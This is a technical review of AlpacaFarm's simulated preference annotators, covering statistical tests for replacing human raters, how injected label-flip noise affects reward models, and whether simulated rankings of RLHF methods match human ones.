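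### Formal tests for replacing a human rater

Agreement figures alone do not settle whether a model can replace a human rater. *ACORN* (2024), which concerns ratings of explanations, measured agreement among human raters, then replaced a randomly chosen rater with a language model and measured it again. It interprets a fall in agreement as a departure from human judgment, and a rise as a sign that the model is consistent with human raters but biased toward the majority. A rise may be welcome if the only goal is good labels, but in a simulator it is a warning sign of too little variability.

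Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison into a statistical test. They hold out each human annotator $j$ in turn. On each item, they calculate what share of the remaining people chose the same label as the model, and what share chose the same label as $j$. Let $\rho^f_j$ be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as $j$, and $\rho^h_j$ the share on which $j$ does at least as well as the model. The null and alternative hypotheses are

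$$H_0: \rho^f_j \le \rho^h_j - \varepsilon \qquad H_1: \rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$$

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. They run a paired t-test comparing the model with each human annotator and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the human annotators. The procedure needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 150 items, depending on the allowance.

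On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some prompting technique. The exception was MT-Bench, whose comparisons of two conversations resemble AlpacaFarm's task. With a plain prompt, no model won against any of the three experts, although GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time. But each item had only about two expert labels, so holding out one expert usually left a single label as the standard.

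The test suits people who want accurate labels better than people who want a simulator. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible annotator under their scoring of discrete labels always predicts the majority vote, so it has no variability. In the equal-difficulty example with three raters, this deterministic annotator would trail a held-out person by less than two percentage points, and the test allows ten. With enough pairs it would pass, even though it makes fixed errors on 28% of them.

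The Alternative Annotator Test is also hard to apply when many people each label a few items, as in much preference data. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove the need for shared annotators. They repeatedly draw a random sample of items, with three human labels for each, then replace one of the three with the model's label. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement in the all-human panel ($R_h$) and in the mixed panel ($R_m$). The hypotheses are

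$$H_0: R_m + \varepsilon \le R_h \qquad H_1: R_m + \varepsilon > R_h, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1\,(1-R_h)$$

The margin $\varepsilon$ lets disagreement in the panel rise by a tenth. The model passes if $R_m + \varepsilon$ exceeds $R_h$ in at least about 95% of the random samples.

Across 20 datasets, 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations passed with the default prompt, and 95 passed with each model's best prompt. About 100 items were often enough. On MultiPref, which records preferences between chatbot answers, the human panels had an alpha of 0.28. Replacing one person with Gemini-3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33, while replacing one with Llama-3.1-8B lowered it to 0.12.

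One dataset had known correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's verdicts against them. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and all 36 less accurate ones failed. They warn that the test cannot detect errors that the model shares with people. A model that guesses at random can pass when human alpha is below 0.1, so they advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs had a human alpha below 0.2.

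A model can also pass against a whole pool of annotators but agree poorly with some of them. On a dataset of conversational safety judgments, four models passed overall, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups tested. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

Omar and colleagues also propose an equivalence version, in which a model fails if it raises agreement by more than the margin. This is closer to what a simulator needs, but each panel still contains only one label from the model, so the test cannot measure how much the model's own labels vary. The deterministic annotator in the equal-difficulty example would pass this version too, because it would lower alpha from 0.25 to about 0.23, well within the margin of 0.075. Omar and colleagues leave a test of the model's whole distribution of labels to future work. Until such a test exists, comparing $A_{HH}$, $A_{SS}$ and $A_{HS}$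 can detect the problem, but it provides no threshold for passing.

### Whether human labels record stable preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues object to using human labels as the standard, because many may not reflect genuine preferences. They draw on survey research, which has long found that people answer questions they have no opinion about, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. If many preference labels are produced this way, a simulated annotator's agreement with them is weaker evidence that it matches what people want.

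Individual annotators rated inconsistently in two datasets that use scales up to 100. In PRISM, one annotator rated the same greeting from a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and zero to a reworded version. Across all pairs of reworded prompts with the same meaning, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

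Annotators who were more consistent than the median also rated content about 13 points more harmful on average. Random label flips would not reproduce this difference, because they favor neither answer. A simulator could therefore match the amount of human inconsistency but not its effect on the verdicts.

These findings apply only partly to choices between two answers. A rater whose scores on a 100-point scale drift may still prefer the same answer each time, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better. The PluriHarms comparison also uses only seven pairs of prompts.

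*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offers more direct evidence, though from a small sample. Ten people judged pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions and repeated 75 of the judgments three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. This rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but the difference could be due to chance. They could also answer "about the same", so they might have been more consistent if they had been forced to choose.

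If AlpacaFarm's raters were equally changeable, much of the human variance of 0.35 would come from individuals contradicting themselves. Raters were steadier on a different task in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where people rated how similar two answers were. Their ratings were stable when they saw the same pair again after a long delay and in reverse order, although different people agreed only modestly (alpha 0.37 for overall similarity). Disagreement between people can therefore reflect lasting differences, so a builder has to measure self-consistency separately.

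Preferences estimated from many labels can be stable even when individual labels are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves and estimated preferences from each. The reliability between halves was 0.97 or higher. This supports rankings based on many labels, but a bias shared by most raters would appear in both halves without lowering the reliability.

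What agreement shows also depends on why people are labeling. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* argues that agreement is a sensible check when annotators apply the designers' standards or report facts, but not when they represent a population's preferences, because those can differ from person to person. AlpacaFarm combines these roles, since it hired raters who matched the authors' choices, then told them to follow their own taste.

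Despite this objection, predicting experiments on human labels is still a reasonable goal for a simulator, since those experiments use the same unstable labels. But if the labels do not reflect what people want, a method that wins in both the simulation and the human experiment may serve people badly.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items to check stability. AlpacaFarm's single figure for human variance combines people changing their answers with lasting differences between people. Having the same workers label some pairs twice would show how much each contributes, and at AlpacaFarm's rates, repeating 500 pairs would cost about $150.

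## How injected label noise changes the training signal

To add noise to AlpacaFarm's training labels, Dubois and colleagues replace half of the pool's labels with coin tosses, which also halves the cost. Half of the tosses match the label the pool would have given, so only a quarter of all labels change.

### How flips shrink a preference

Let $p$ be the probability that the annotator prefers a given answer, and let $e$ be the flip rate. The dataset records a preference for that answer if the annotator chose it and the label stayed, or if the annotator chose the other answer and the label flipped. The new probability is therefore

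$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

If the flip rate $e$ is below one half, the answer that was preferred more often before the noise is still preferred more often after it. Its margin above 50% is multiplied by $1-2e$. At AlpacaFarm's flip rate of 25%, this halves the margin, so a 90% preference becomes 70%.

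The Bradley–Terry model turns these probabilities into scores. The gap between two answers' scores equals the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a 90% preference corresponds to a gap of 2.20, which flips reduce to 0.85. Flips roughly halve the gap for close pairs but shrink it much more for clear ones. The gap for clear pairs shrinks more because flips keep $p'$ at or below 75%, which limits the gap to 1.10.

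### What a flipped label is worth

Flips also make each label less informative. Suppose the annotator prefers answers that include an example 55% of the time, and the dataset has 100 pairs in which only one answer includes one. With clean labels, the chance that the majority of labels will favor answers without an example is about 16%. If flips reduce the preference to 52.5%, that chance rises to about 31%. Reducing it to 16% again would take 400 noisy labels.

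Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity, gives the general rule. A clean label carries $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$ units of information about $p$, and a flipped one carries $\frac{(1-2e)^2}{p'(1-p')}$. Dividing the second expression by the first gives the value of a noisy label relative to a clean one:

$$(1-2e)^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{p'(1-p')}$$

For evenly matched answers the fraction equals one, so at a flip rate of 25% each noisy label is worth a quarter of a clean label. AlpacaFarm's 10,000 noisy training labels are then worth about 2,500 clean ones, and fewer for clear-cut pairs:

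| Preference before flips | Preference after 25% flips | Score gap before | Score gap after | Clean labels that 10,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 52.5% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2,480 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 1.10 | 0.51 | 2,000 |
| 90% | 70% | 2.20 | 0.85 | 1,070 |
| 99% | 74.5% | 4.60 | 1.07 | 130 |

Half of the 10,000 labels come from the pool, so deleting the random labels would leave 5,000 clean ones. Those would be at least twice as informative as the full noisy set. The random labels do harm because nothing in the dataset identifies them.

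The noise may therefore act partly like a smaller dataset. A matched-size control would test this by comparing a reward model trained on 2,500 clean pool labels, which would cost about $30, with one trained on 10,000 noisy labels. If the two models behaved alike, AlpacaFarm's noise could be reproducing the effects of scarce data instead of anything specific to human inconsistency. Dubois and colleagues varied the noise and the pool but not the number of labels.

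Label smoothing would provide a useful second control. It keeps all 10,000 pool labels but trains the reward model to be less certain of them. With $\Delta$ again for the preferred answer's lead in score, the loss on each pair becomes

$$-(1-e)\log\sigma(\Delta) - e\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The smoothed loss equals the average loss over all possible random flips. Smoothing therefore shrinks the score gaps as flips do, but without making about 2,500 labels wrong. Training on 2,500 clean labels instead removes information without shrinking the gaps.

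*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) varied dataset size and flip rate separately, which allows a rough check of whether flipped labels act largely like missing data. On SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, each doubling of the data raised accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7% on average, depending on the model. Flipping 30% of the labels should reduce the effective amount of data to 16% (0.4 squared), or about 2.6 halvings. If each halving lowers accuracy as much as a doubling raises it, accuracy should fall by 6% to 12%. The measured drop was 6% to 15%, which fits the idea, though the ranges are wide and come from one dataset.

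### Whether the underlying preference survives

Dubois and colleagues claim that label flips leave the underlying preference unchanged, which is true of the direction of each preference. Uniform flips also preserve the expected order of win-rates, which is why the evaluation annotator omits them. But flips do change the score gaps, and they can change the reward model.

Best-of-*n* sampling uses only the order of the scores, so shrinking the gaps between them does not change which response is selected. In PPO, halving the scores has the same effect as doubling the coefficient on the KL penalty. Dubois and colleagues chose a coefficient of 0.02 for PPO with human labels and 0.002 in simulation, and they note that suitable values depend on the scale of the scores and on when training stops.

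Noise explains the direction of that difference but probably not its size. If all pairs are equally hard, the measured variances imply that people make their usual choice 75% of the time and the training annotator 65%. Those rates correspond to score gaps of 1.10 and 0.62, so noise alone would make the coefficient in simulation about half as large as the one for human labels, rather than a tenth as large.

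Flips can also change the order of the scores, even with unlimited data. In a Bradley–Terry model, the score gap between B and D equals the gap between B and C plus the gap between C and D, but the gaps implied by flipped labels may not add up this way. Suppose the true scores are A = 5, B = 4, C = 2 and D = 0, and the data compare A with D, B with C, and C with D. After 25% of labels are flipped, they imply a gap of 1.08 between A and D and 0.80 for each of the other two pairs. A model fitted to these labels places B 1.60 above D, and therefore above A, although most labels for each compared pair still favor the better answer.

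Such reversals need large gaps, so they may be rare in AlpacaFarm, whose pairs come from a single model. Its pairs also don't share answers, unlike the pairs in this example. But a reward model links comparisons through shared features such as length or accuracy, which could produce the same distortion.

Random label errors are more likely to change a reward model's verdicts when training data is limited. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed different shares of the labels in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training comparisons, and trained reward models on the results. With 30% of the labels reversed, DeBERTa, a small network with 86 million parameters, disagreed on 20% of test pairs with the version trained on the original labels. Two models trained on the original labels with different random seeds would also disagree on some pairs, so the reversed labels may not account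 for all of the disagreement.

Accuracy reflects only part of the damage from label noise. Shen and colleagues tested four models on four datasets and found that 13 of the 16 combinations kept at least 90% of their accuracy with 30% of labels flipped, although the predicted probabilities moved toward 50%, as the formula implies. Guessing scores 50%, so a model that falls from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses about a third of its advantage over guessing. The two worst results came from Llama2-7B, the tested model closest to AlpacaFarm's LLaMA 7B.

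Wu likewise found that score gaps shrank well before accuracy collapsed. The average gap halved at a flip rate of 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma-2-2B. The formula predicts halving at 25% for close pairs and earlier for clear ones, so it cannot by itself explain Gemma's result. Both models trained for only one pass through the data, so even without injected noise, their score gaps may have been smaller than the labels support.

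The DeBERTa models trained on noisier labels also relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped. This is probably because the answers in almost every pair differ in length, so a model can still learn a preference for length when the labels are too noisy for it to learn subtler preferences. Both people and AlpacaFarm's annotators tend to prefer longer answers, so the added flips could make AlpacaFarm's reward models favor length more than its annotators do.

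Label noise seems to most reduce a reward model's ability to make fine distinctions. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some training labels with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with known better answers. Average accuracy was 80.4% with 25% random labels, 75.7% with 50%, which matches AlpacaFarm's noise, and 72.2% with 75%. As the share of random labels rose from 25% to 75%, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 87.2% on ordinary chat comparisons and from 67.8% to 54.8%, which is close to guessing, on a harder set.

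### How human disagreement differs

A uniform flip rate adds the most disagreement to the pairs people agree on most. If everyone prefers the same answer, a 25% flip rate reduces its share from 100% to 75%, but if people split evenly, the split stays even. Human annotators, by contrast, disagree most when two answers are close. Wu cites work by Zhang and colleagues which found that systematic factors, rather than chance, caused diverging preferences on more than 30% of examples.

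Flips can still bring an overconfident annotator closer to people. In the equal-difficulty example, adding 25% flips reduces the average squared gap between people and the deterministic annotator from 0.20 to 0.07, because the annotator then matches people exactly on the 72% of pairs where it picks the better answer. The remaining gap comes from the other 28%, where it still favors the worse answer.

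The most common alternative to uniform flips is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which mistakes become less likely as the difference in quality grows. With $R$ for an answer's true quality and $\kappa$ for the annotator's rationality,

$$P(y_0 \text{ preferred to } y_1) = \sigma\big(\kappa\,[R(y_0) - R(y_1)]\big)$$

At $\kappa = 0$ the annotator chooses at random, and as $\kappa$ grows it approaches perfect consistency. Halving $\kappa$ halves every score gap, which changes the preference probabilities of close pairs about as much as flipping 25% of the labels does. But a 99% preference falls only to 91%, compared with 74.5% under flips. The score gaps also remain additive, so a Bradley–Terry model can fit these labels exactly with only a change of scale.

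Under Boltzmann choice, the probability of a labeling error depends only on the difference in quality between the two answers. Nguyen and colleagues found that the spread of human ratings also depends on the quality of the answer being rated. They measured how far individual ratings spread around the average for 7,200 machine translations, each rated by several Mechanical Turk workers. On a scale from 0 to 100, their fitted standard deviation is about 6 for a translation with an average rating of 10 or 90, and more than 30 for one with an average of 50.

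Under this model, a simulated rater scores a 60-point translation above a 50-point one only 59% of the time, but scores a 95-point translation above an 85-point one 83% of the time. Uniform flips and Boltzmann choice would treat both pairs alike, because the difference is ten points in each.

Nguyen and colleagues also simulated coarse rating scales by rounding scores, and harsh or generous raters by raising scores between 0 and 1 to a power $\rho$, where values above 1 lower the scores. They did not fit either simulation to human data. With at least six rating levels, rounding did not reduce the gains from training, and most degrees of skew reduced them by less than 10%. Variance matching that of human ratings cut the gains by about 30%. Even this variance model applies the same noise to all translations with the same average rating, and the researchers acknowledge that real noise probably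 depends on the text.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that tests learning methods against several kinds of imperfect simulated teacher. The tasks are simulated walking and robotic manipulation, so the true score of every behavior is available. One teacher makes Boltzmann choices, and another reverses 10% of its labels at random. Others declare ties between similar behaviors, skip pairs in which neither behavior is good, or give more weight to the end of a behavior. Each teacher has only one imperfection, which makes the effect of that imperfection easier to isolate.

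Both learning methods that Lee and colleagues tested worked fairly well when teachers gave no wrong labels, but often did poorly when teachers reversed labels at random or made Boltzmann choices. On a difficult four-legged walking task, teachers who skipped pairs or declared ties were more useful than a perfect one. AlpacaFarm forces a choice, so its annotators can't skip pairs or declare ties, and flipping labels can't correct the near-random ones that result.

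Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, add noise to the true scores before comparing them, which mostly flips labels between behaviors of similar quality. In their simulated control tasks, moderate noise sometimes improved the trained agent even though it made the reward model less accurate. They suspect that the noise works like label smoothing. A simulator with the wrong kind of noise could therefore overestimate or underestimate how well an agent trained on human labels would perform. They recommend fitting the noise to measurements of people.

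### Random and structured noise in recent tests

Uniform flipping remains common in language-model research. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes it as a standard protocol for simulating noisy human labels. Other recent work varies the flip rate between pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates each pair's flip rate from its content and the relation between the two answers. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests both uniform noise and noise concentrated on close calls, and reports that its methods withstand annotator noise. However, its labels record which of two preferences is stronger, so the result may not carry over to ordinary comparisons.

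Wu provides the most direct comparison of random and structured noise, reversing 30% of labels in three ways. Reversing a random 30% changed DeBERTa's predictions on 20% of test pairs, and reversing the 30% with the largest score gaps changed them on 23%. Reversing the 30% with the smallest gaps changed them on 40% and nearly destroyed the training signal in both DeBERTa and Gemma. Wu concludes that structured errors can do far more damage than random ones at the same rate.

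Wu's test overstates the harm of ordinary disagreement because it reverses every label in the selected group, whereas unsure raters only move a preference toward 50%. The amount of damage is also surprising. If people were evenly split on these pairs, reversing the labels would do little harm on average, because it would replace one random label with another. The preferences on these pairs must have been clearer than the small score gaps suggest.

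*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that reversing the 20% of labels with the weakest measured preference improved the reward model, apparently because many of those labels were already wrong. This looks like the opposite of Wu's result, but the two are compatible if this paper's method found mostly mislabeled pairs and Wu's found close pairs with mostly correct labels. The effect of structured noise depends heavily on which pairs receive it.

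A simulator could set the noise for each pair by how much the pool's labels disagree. Four pool labels per pair would cost $48 per 1,000 pairs, about a sixth of the price of one human label per pair, and would roughly show which pairs are close. However, models predict human disagreement poorly, so this method could add noise to the wrong pairs. Uniform flips avoid that risk because they require no estimate of difficulty.

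## Checking whether simulated rankings of training methods match human ones

A simulator's variability, noise and agreement with humans matter only if experiments using its labels rank training methods the way human experiments do. Dubois and colleagues tested whether the rankings match by running the same methods through two pipelines, one in which simulated annotators provided the labels and judged the results, and one in which crowdworkers did both.

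### Results from the two pipelines

Every trained method started from LLaMA 7B, and the judges compared each model's answers with Davinci003's on the 805 evaluation instructions. Dubois and colleagues took the instructions from five public test sets because they could not release the questions real users had asked their online demo.

Both judges also scored four models the researchers had not trained: GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci001 (an older OpenAI model) and LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning. SFT 10k is the starting point for the preference methods. SFT 52k is the original Alpaca model, which was trained on all 52,000 example answers but no preference labels.

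| System | Simulated win-rate | Human win-rate | Difference (points) | What changes between pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% | +9.2 | Judge |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% | +8.5 | Judge |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% | −8.3 | Training labels and judge |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% | −5.7 | Training labels and judge |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% | −3.8 | Training labels and judge |
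| SFT 52k | 39.2% | 40.7% | −1.5 | Judge |
| SFT 10k | 36.7% | 44.3% | −7.6 | Judge |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% | −1.3 | Training labels and judge |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% | −8.1 | Judge |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3% | 6.5% | +4.8 | Judge |

The paper's abstract mentions eleven models, but only these ten have both figures. Six are the same model in both pipelines, so comparing their figures tests only the judge. Comparing the other four also tests whether simulated labels can replace human labels during training.

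The pipelines are not fully independent, because Dubois and colleagues tuned the methods in simulation first, then searched the same ranges of settings when they trained on human labels. The human figure for best-of-*n* may also come from a smaller *n* than the table gives, since elsewhere the paper reports 51% for best-of-16 and ranks it second to PPO among human-trained methods.

Most of the win-rates have a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is what sampling 805 instructions alone would produce. These standard errors therefore seem to leave out the variation from training the same method again. If the sampling errors of two win-rates are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points, but it may be somewhat smaller because all the models answered the same instructions.

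### What the correlation of 0.98 measures

Dubois and colleagues summarize the match between the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With $d_i$ for the difference between system $i$'s ranks in the two pipelines and $n$ for the number of systems,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The two rankings are the same except that ChatGPT swaps places with PPO, and SFT 52k with SFT 10k. Each swap moves two systems by one place, so the squared rank differences add up to 4. With ten systems, the correlation is $1 - 24/990$, or about 0.98, as reported.

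Much of that figure comes from easy comparisons. GPT-4 leads untuned LLaMA 7B by 68 points in simulation and 63 with people, so almost any judge would put them in the right order. A simulator that placed the four outside models correctly but ordered the other six systems at random would still average a correlation of 0.72 over all ten. If it completely reversed the order of those six, the correlation would be 0.44.

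Dubois and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 without the four outside models, which matches a single swap of neighbors among six systems ($1 - 12/210$). Only six of the 720 possible orders do at least this well: the correct order and the five that swap one neighboring pair. A random order would therefore match the human ranking this closely less than 1% of the time.

Only four of the six systems learned from preference labels: PPO, best-of-1024, expert iteration and binary FeedME. They rank in the same order in both pipelines, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This is the most relevant result for a researcher choosing a training method in simulation, and it is encouraging, but four methods are not many. The order could also have been different, since best-of-1024 finished well ahead of PPO when the single-prompt GPT-4 annotator both labeled the training data and judged the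 outputs.

The correlation for six systems could easily change because some of the results are close. SFT 10k leads binary FeedME by only 0.1 points in simulation. Reversing those two would have lowered the six-system correlation from 0.94 to 0.83, but the correlation for all ten systems only from 0.98 to 0.95. PPO's simulated lead over best-of-1024 is 1.8 points. If that is the true difference, a new set of 805 instructions would reverse their order nearly one time in four.

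However, the human ranking is also uncertain. Even if the human win-rates in the table were exactly right, repeating the human evaluation with new instructions would swap at least one neighboring pair of the six systems nearly half the time. A simulated ranking that differs from the human one by a single swap is therefore about as close a match as this experiment could show.

### Where the rankings disagree

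The disagreement over supervised fine-tuning could be noise. People preferred SFT 10k to SFT 52k by 3.6 points, and the simulator preferred SFT 52k by 2.5. Both leads are smaller than two standard errors. Both pipelines use the same two models, and neither model was trained on preference labels, so any real disagreement would come from the judges.

Chance cannot explain why the simulator and people ranked ChatGPT and PPO differently. People put PPO ahead by 2.2 points, less than one standard error. Stanford CRFM announced that PPO "even outperforms ChatGPT", but the human results do not establish which is better. The simulator put ChatGPT ahead by 14.6 points, about six standard errors. The simulated and human gaps differ by 16.8 points, nearly five times the standard error of that difference. This swap affects Spearman's correlation as much as the one between the two SFT models because the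 correlation uses only ranks.

Dubois and colleagues consider neither swap a major mistake, since they would not expect a seven-billion-parameter model to substantially outperform ChatGPT. This may be a good defense of the simulator as a judge of quality, but a simulator is supposed to predict the human experiment, even where the crowdworkers' preferences are questionable. Swaps with ChatGPT matter less to someone choosing between training methods, because ChatGPT is not one of the options.

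### Whether answer length explains the ChatGPT result

Dubois and colleagues attribute PPO's surprising result with human judges to answer length. They had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters so that the answers would fit in the simulated annotators' prompts, and both human and simulated judges tend to prefer longer answers. ChatGPT's answers averaged 333 characters. Answers from PPO trained on human labels averaged 683 after 40 training steps and 624 after 80, around the point where its performance peaked.

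Length could explain why people favored PPO, but it does not explain why the simulated annotators did not. Both groups saw ChatGPT answers written under the same limit, and PPO trained in simulation also wrote long answers, averaging 638 characters after 20 steps and 863 after 80. The simulated annotators preferred longer answers at least as often as people did, so they should have favored PPO too if length were the deciding factor. However, these length preferences were measured on pairs written by the SFT model, and they may differ when one answer is from ChatGPT.

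As further evidence, Dubois and colleagues cite AlpacaEval, their automatic evaluation tool, which gave ChatGPT 89% without the length limit and PPO 44%. This suggests that the limit hurt ChatGPT, but AlpacaEval also uses a different judge and involved no human raters. Having crowdworkers judge unrestricted ChatGPT answers would test this more directly and would cost $242 at AlpacaFarm's rates.

The simulator may instead favor ChatGPT because of the models in its pool. Simulated annotators tend to favor their own model's answers, so when ChatGPT is compared with Davinci003, the biases of the pool's four ChatGPT annotators and four Davinci003 annotators roughly cancel. But when PPO is compared with Davinci003, only the Davinci003 annotators are judging their own model's answers, and their bias lowers PPO's win-rate.

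This bias alone is probably too small to explain the disagreement. It affects four of the 13 annotators, so to account for the gap, each would have to choose its own model's answer about 55 percentage points more often than it otherwise would. If the five GPT-4 annotators also favored ChatGPT, the required bias would fall to about 24 points. The simulator rated GPT-4 9.2 points higher than people did, which fits a preference for related models. However, it rated Davinci001, another OpenAI model, 8.1 points lower than people did.

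Alternatively, the simulated judges may have detected errors that crowdworkers missed. The longer PPO answers still contained invented facts, and Dubois and colleagues say it is unclear whether preference training improved accuracy. In that case, the simulator could correctly rank ChatGPT higher but mispredict what crowdworkers would choose. Comparing the judgments of other developers' models with those of expert human raters would help distinguish the two explanations.

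### How much each method improves on its starting point

A ranking does not show how much a method helps, so the two pipelines should also agree on the gain over SFT 10k. With independent errors, each gain in this table has a standard error of about 2.4 points:

| Method | Simulated gain over SFT 10k (points) | Human gain over SFT 10k (points) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Best-of-1024 | +8.3 | +6.4 |
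| Expert iteration | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| SFT 52k | +2.5 | −3.6 |
| Binary FeedME | −0.1 | −6.4 |

The pipelines agree closely on PPO, and both show a clear gain for best-of-1024. They support different conclusions about the other two preference methods. Expert iteration produces about half of PPO's gain in simulation but only about an eighth with human labels, which is hard to distinguish from no gain. Binary FeedME appears harmless in simulation but seems to make the model worse with human labels.

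These differences matter when a researcher weighs quality against computation, since best-of-1024 needs 1,024 answers for every request and expert iteration needs only one. In simulation, expert iteration keeps more than half of best-of-1024's gain, which could make it the sensible choice, but the human results give much less reason to choose it.

However, every gain in the human evaluation is measured from the same SFT 10k win-rate of 44.3%. If the true figure is 41%, about two standard errors lower, expert iteration gains 4.7 points, binary FeedME loses only 3.1, and PPO gains 14.1, well above its simulated gain. An overestimated baseline could therefore explain why the human and simulated results disagree about the weaker methods, but they would then disagree about PPO. Evaluating SFT 10k again with more instructions would be an inexpensive way to reduce this uncertainty.

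Comparing the preference methods directly avoids the baseline problem. PPO leads binary FeedME by 10.2 points in simulation and by 17.2 in human evaluation. Best-of-1024 leads expert iteration by 3.1 points in simulation and by 5.0 in human evaluation. The simulated rankings put these methods in the same order as the human ones but with smaller gaps, as a noisy judge would. A researcher who discards methods over small simulated differences might therefore miss differences that people would notice.

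The pipelines do support some of the same broader conclusions. Supervised fine-tuning adds more than any preference method does afterward, raising LLaMA's win-rate by 25 points according to the simulator and 38 according to people. The three methods that use a reward model and have results in both pipelines also beat binary FeedME, which fine-tunes directly on preferred answers.

### Methods without human results

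DPO, Quark and binary reward conditioning have simulated win-rates (46.8%, 35.6% and 32.4%) but no human ones. Dubois and colleagues left Quark and reward conditioning out of the human evaluation because both methods had performed poorly in development. The results table in the conference version of the paper omits DPO, and a later version adds it without a human win-rate.

Leaving out weak methods saves money, but it means nobody checked whether the simulator was right to reject them. The validation could reveal that a method that looks good in simulation fails with human labels, but not that a rejected method would have worked. The second error is harder to discover later, because researchers have no reason to pay for human labels for a method they have already rejected.

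DPO and PPO are tied for first in simulation at 46.8%, but DPO has no human result, so the top of the simulated ranking can't be fully checked. If human annotators had ranked DPO between PPO and best-of-1024, the simulation would have been right about the leading group. If they had ranked it below expert iteration, a researcher who relied on the simulation could have picked a much weaker method.

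Adding human results for the three missing methods would have cost little. All methods can learn from the same 10,000 human labels, which Dubois and colleagues had already paid for, so each extra method needed only computing time and a $242 human evaluation. The three evaluations would have cost $726. They would have raised the number of preference methods with human results from four to seven and lowered the chance of the rankings matching perfectly at random from one in 24 to one in 5,040.

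### Replacing the judge or the whole pipeline

Most tests of simulated evaluation replace only the final judge. Researchers rank a set of finished models once with a language model and once with people, then correlate the rankings. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, for example, claims that its rankings closely match those based on human annotators. Han and Kim's study of five judges has the same design.

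Testing a simulated judge on finished models does not show what happens when simulated labels are also used to train the models. Suppose the judge and people rank ten finished chatbots the same way. A reward model trained on the simulated labels could still give high scores to habits that none of those chatbots has, and PPO could then exaggerate those habits. The judge would have to rank answers unlike any in the test, and it might give high ratings to the habits that its own labels had encouraged.

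To separate the two effects, let $W_{ts}$ be a method's win-rate after training on labels from source $t$, as judged by the simulator, and let $W_{th}$ be its win-rate as judged by people. The source $t$ is $s$ for the simulator or $h$ for people. The difference between AlpacaFarm's two pipelines is then

$$W_{ss} - W_{hh} = (W_{ss} - W_{hs}) + (W_{hs} - W_{hh})$$

The first bracket measures the effect of changing the training labels while the simulator remains the judge. The second measures the effect of changing the judge for a model trained on human labels. For PPO, the total is −8.3 points, but Dubois and colleagues do not report $W_{hs}$, so their results do not show how much of the total comes from each effect.

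The leaderboard in the software package *alpaca eval* helps to estimate the missing figure. Its GPT-4 judge gives PPO trained on human labels a win-rate of 41.2% against Davinci003, compared with 55.1% from AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers. But this judge also gives lower win-rates than AlpacaFarm's pool: 26.5% rather than 39.2% for Alpaca 7B, presumably the same model as SFT 52k, and 15.2% rather than 24.4% for Davinci001.

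Davinci003 scores 50% against itself by definition, with either human or simulated judges. Drawing a straight line between that point and Alpaca 7B's human and simulated scores puts PPO trained on human labels at about 46% on the simulated pool's scale. On this rough estimate, the pool would score PPO almost the same whether its training labels came from people or the simulator. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the version trained on human labels, so the pool's scores may reflect little of whatever those labels added.

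The estimate depends on two reference points and assumes that the leaderboard used similar answers. Measuring $W_{hs}$ directly would be better and would require no new human labels. The evaluation annotator costs $12 per 1,000 comparisons, so scoring one model on all 805 instructions would cost about $10, and scoring all four human-trained models about $40. The results would show whether AlpacaFarm's compressed differences come from training or from judging.

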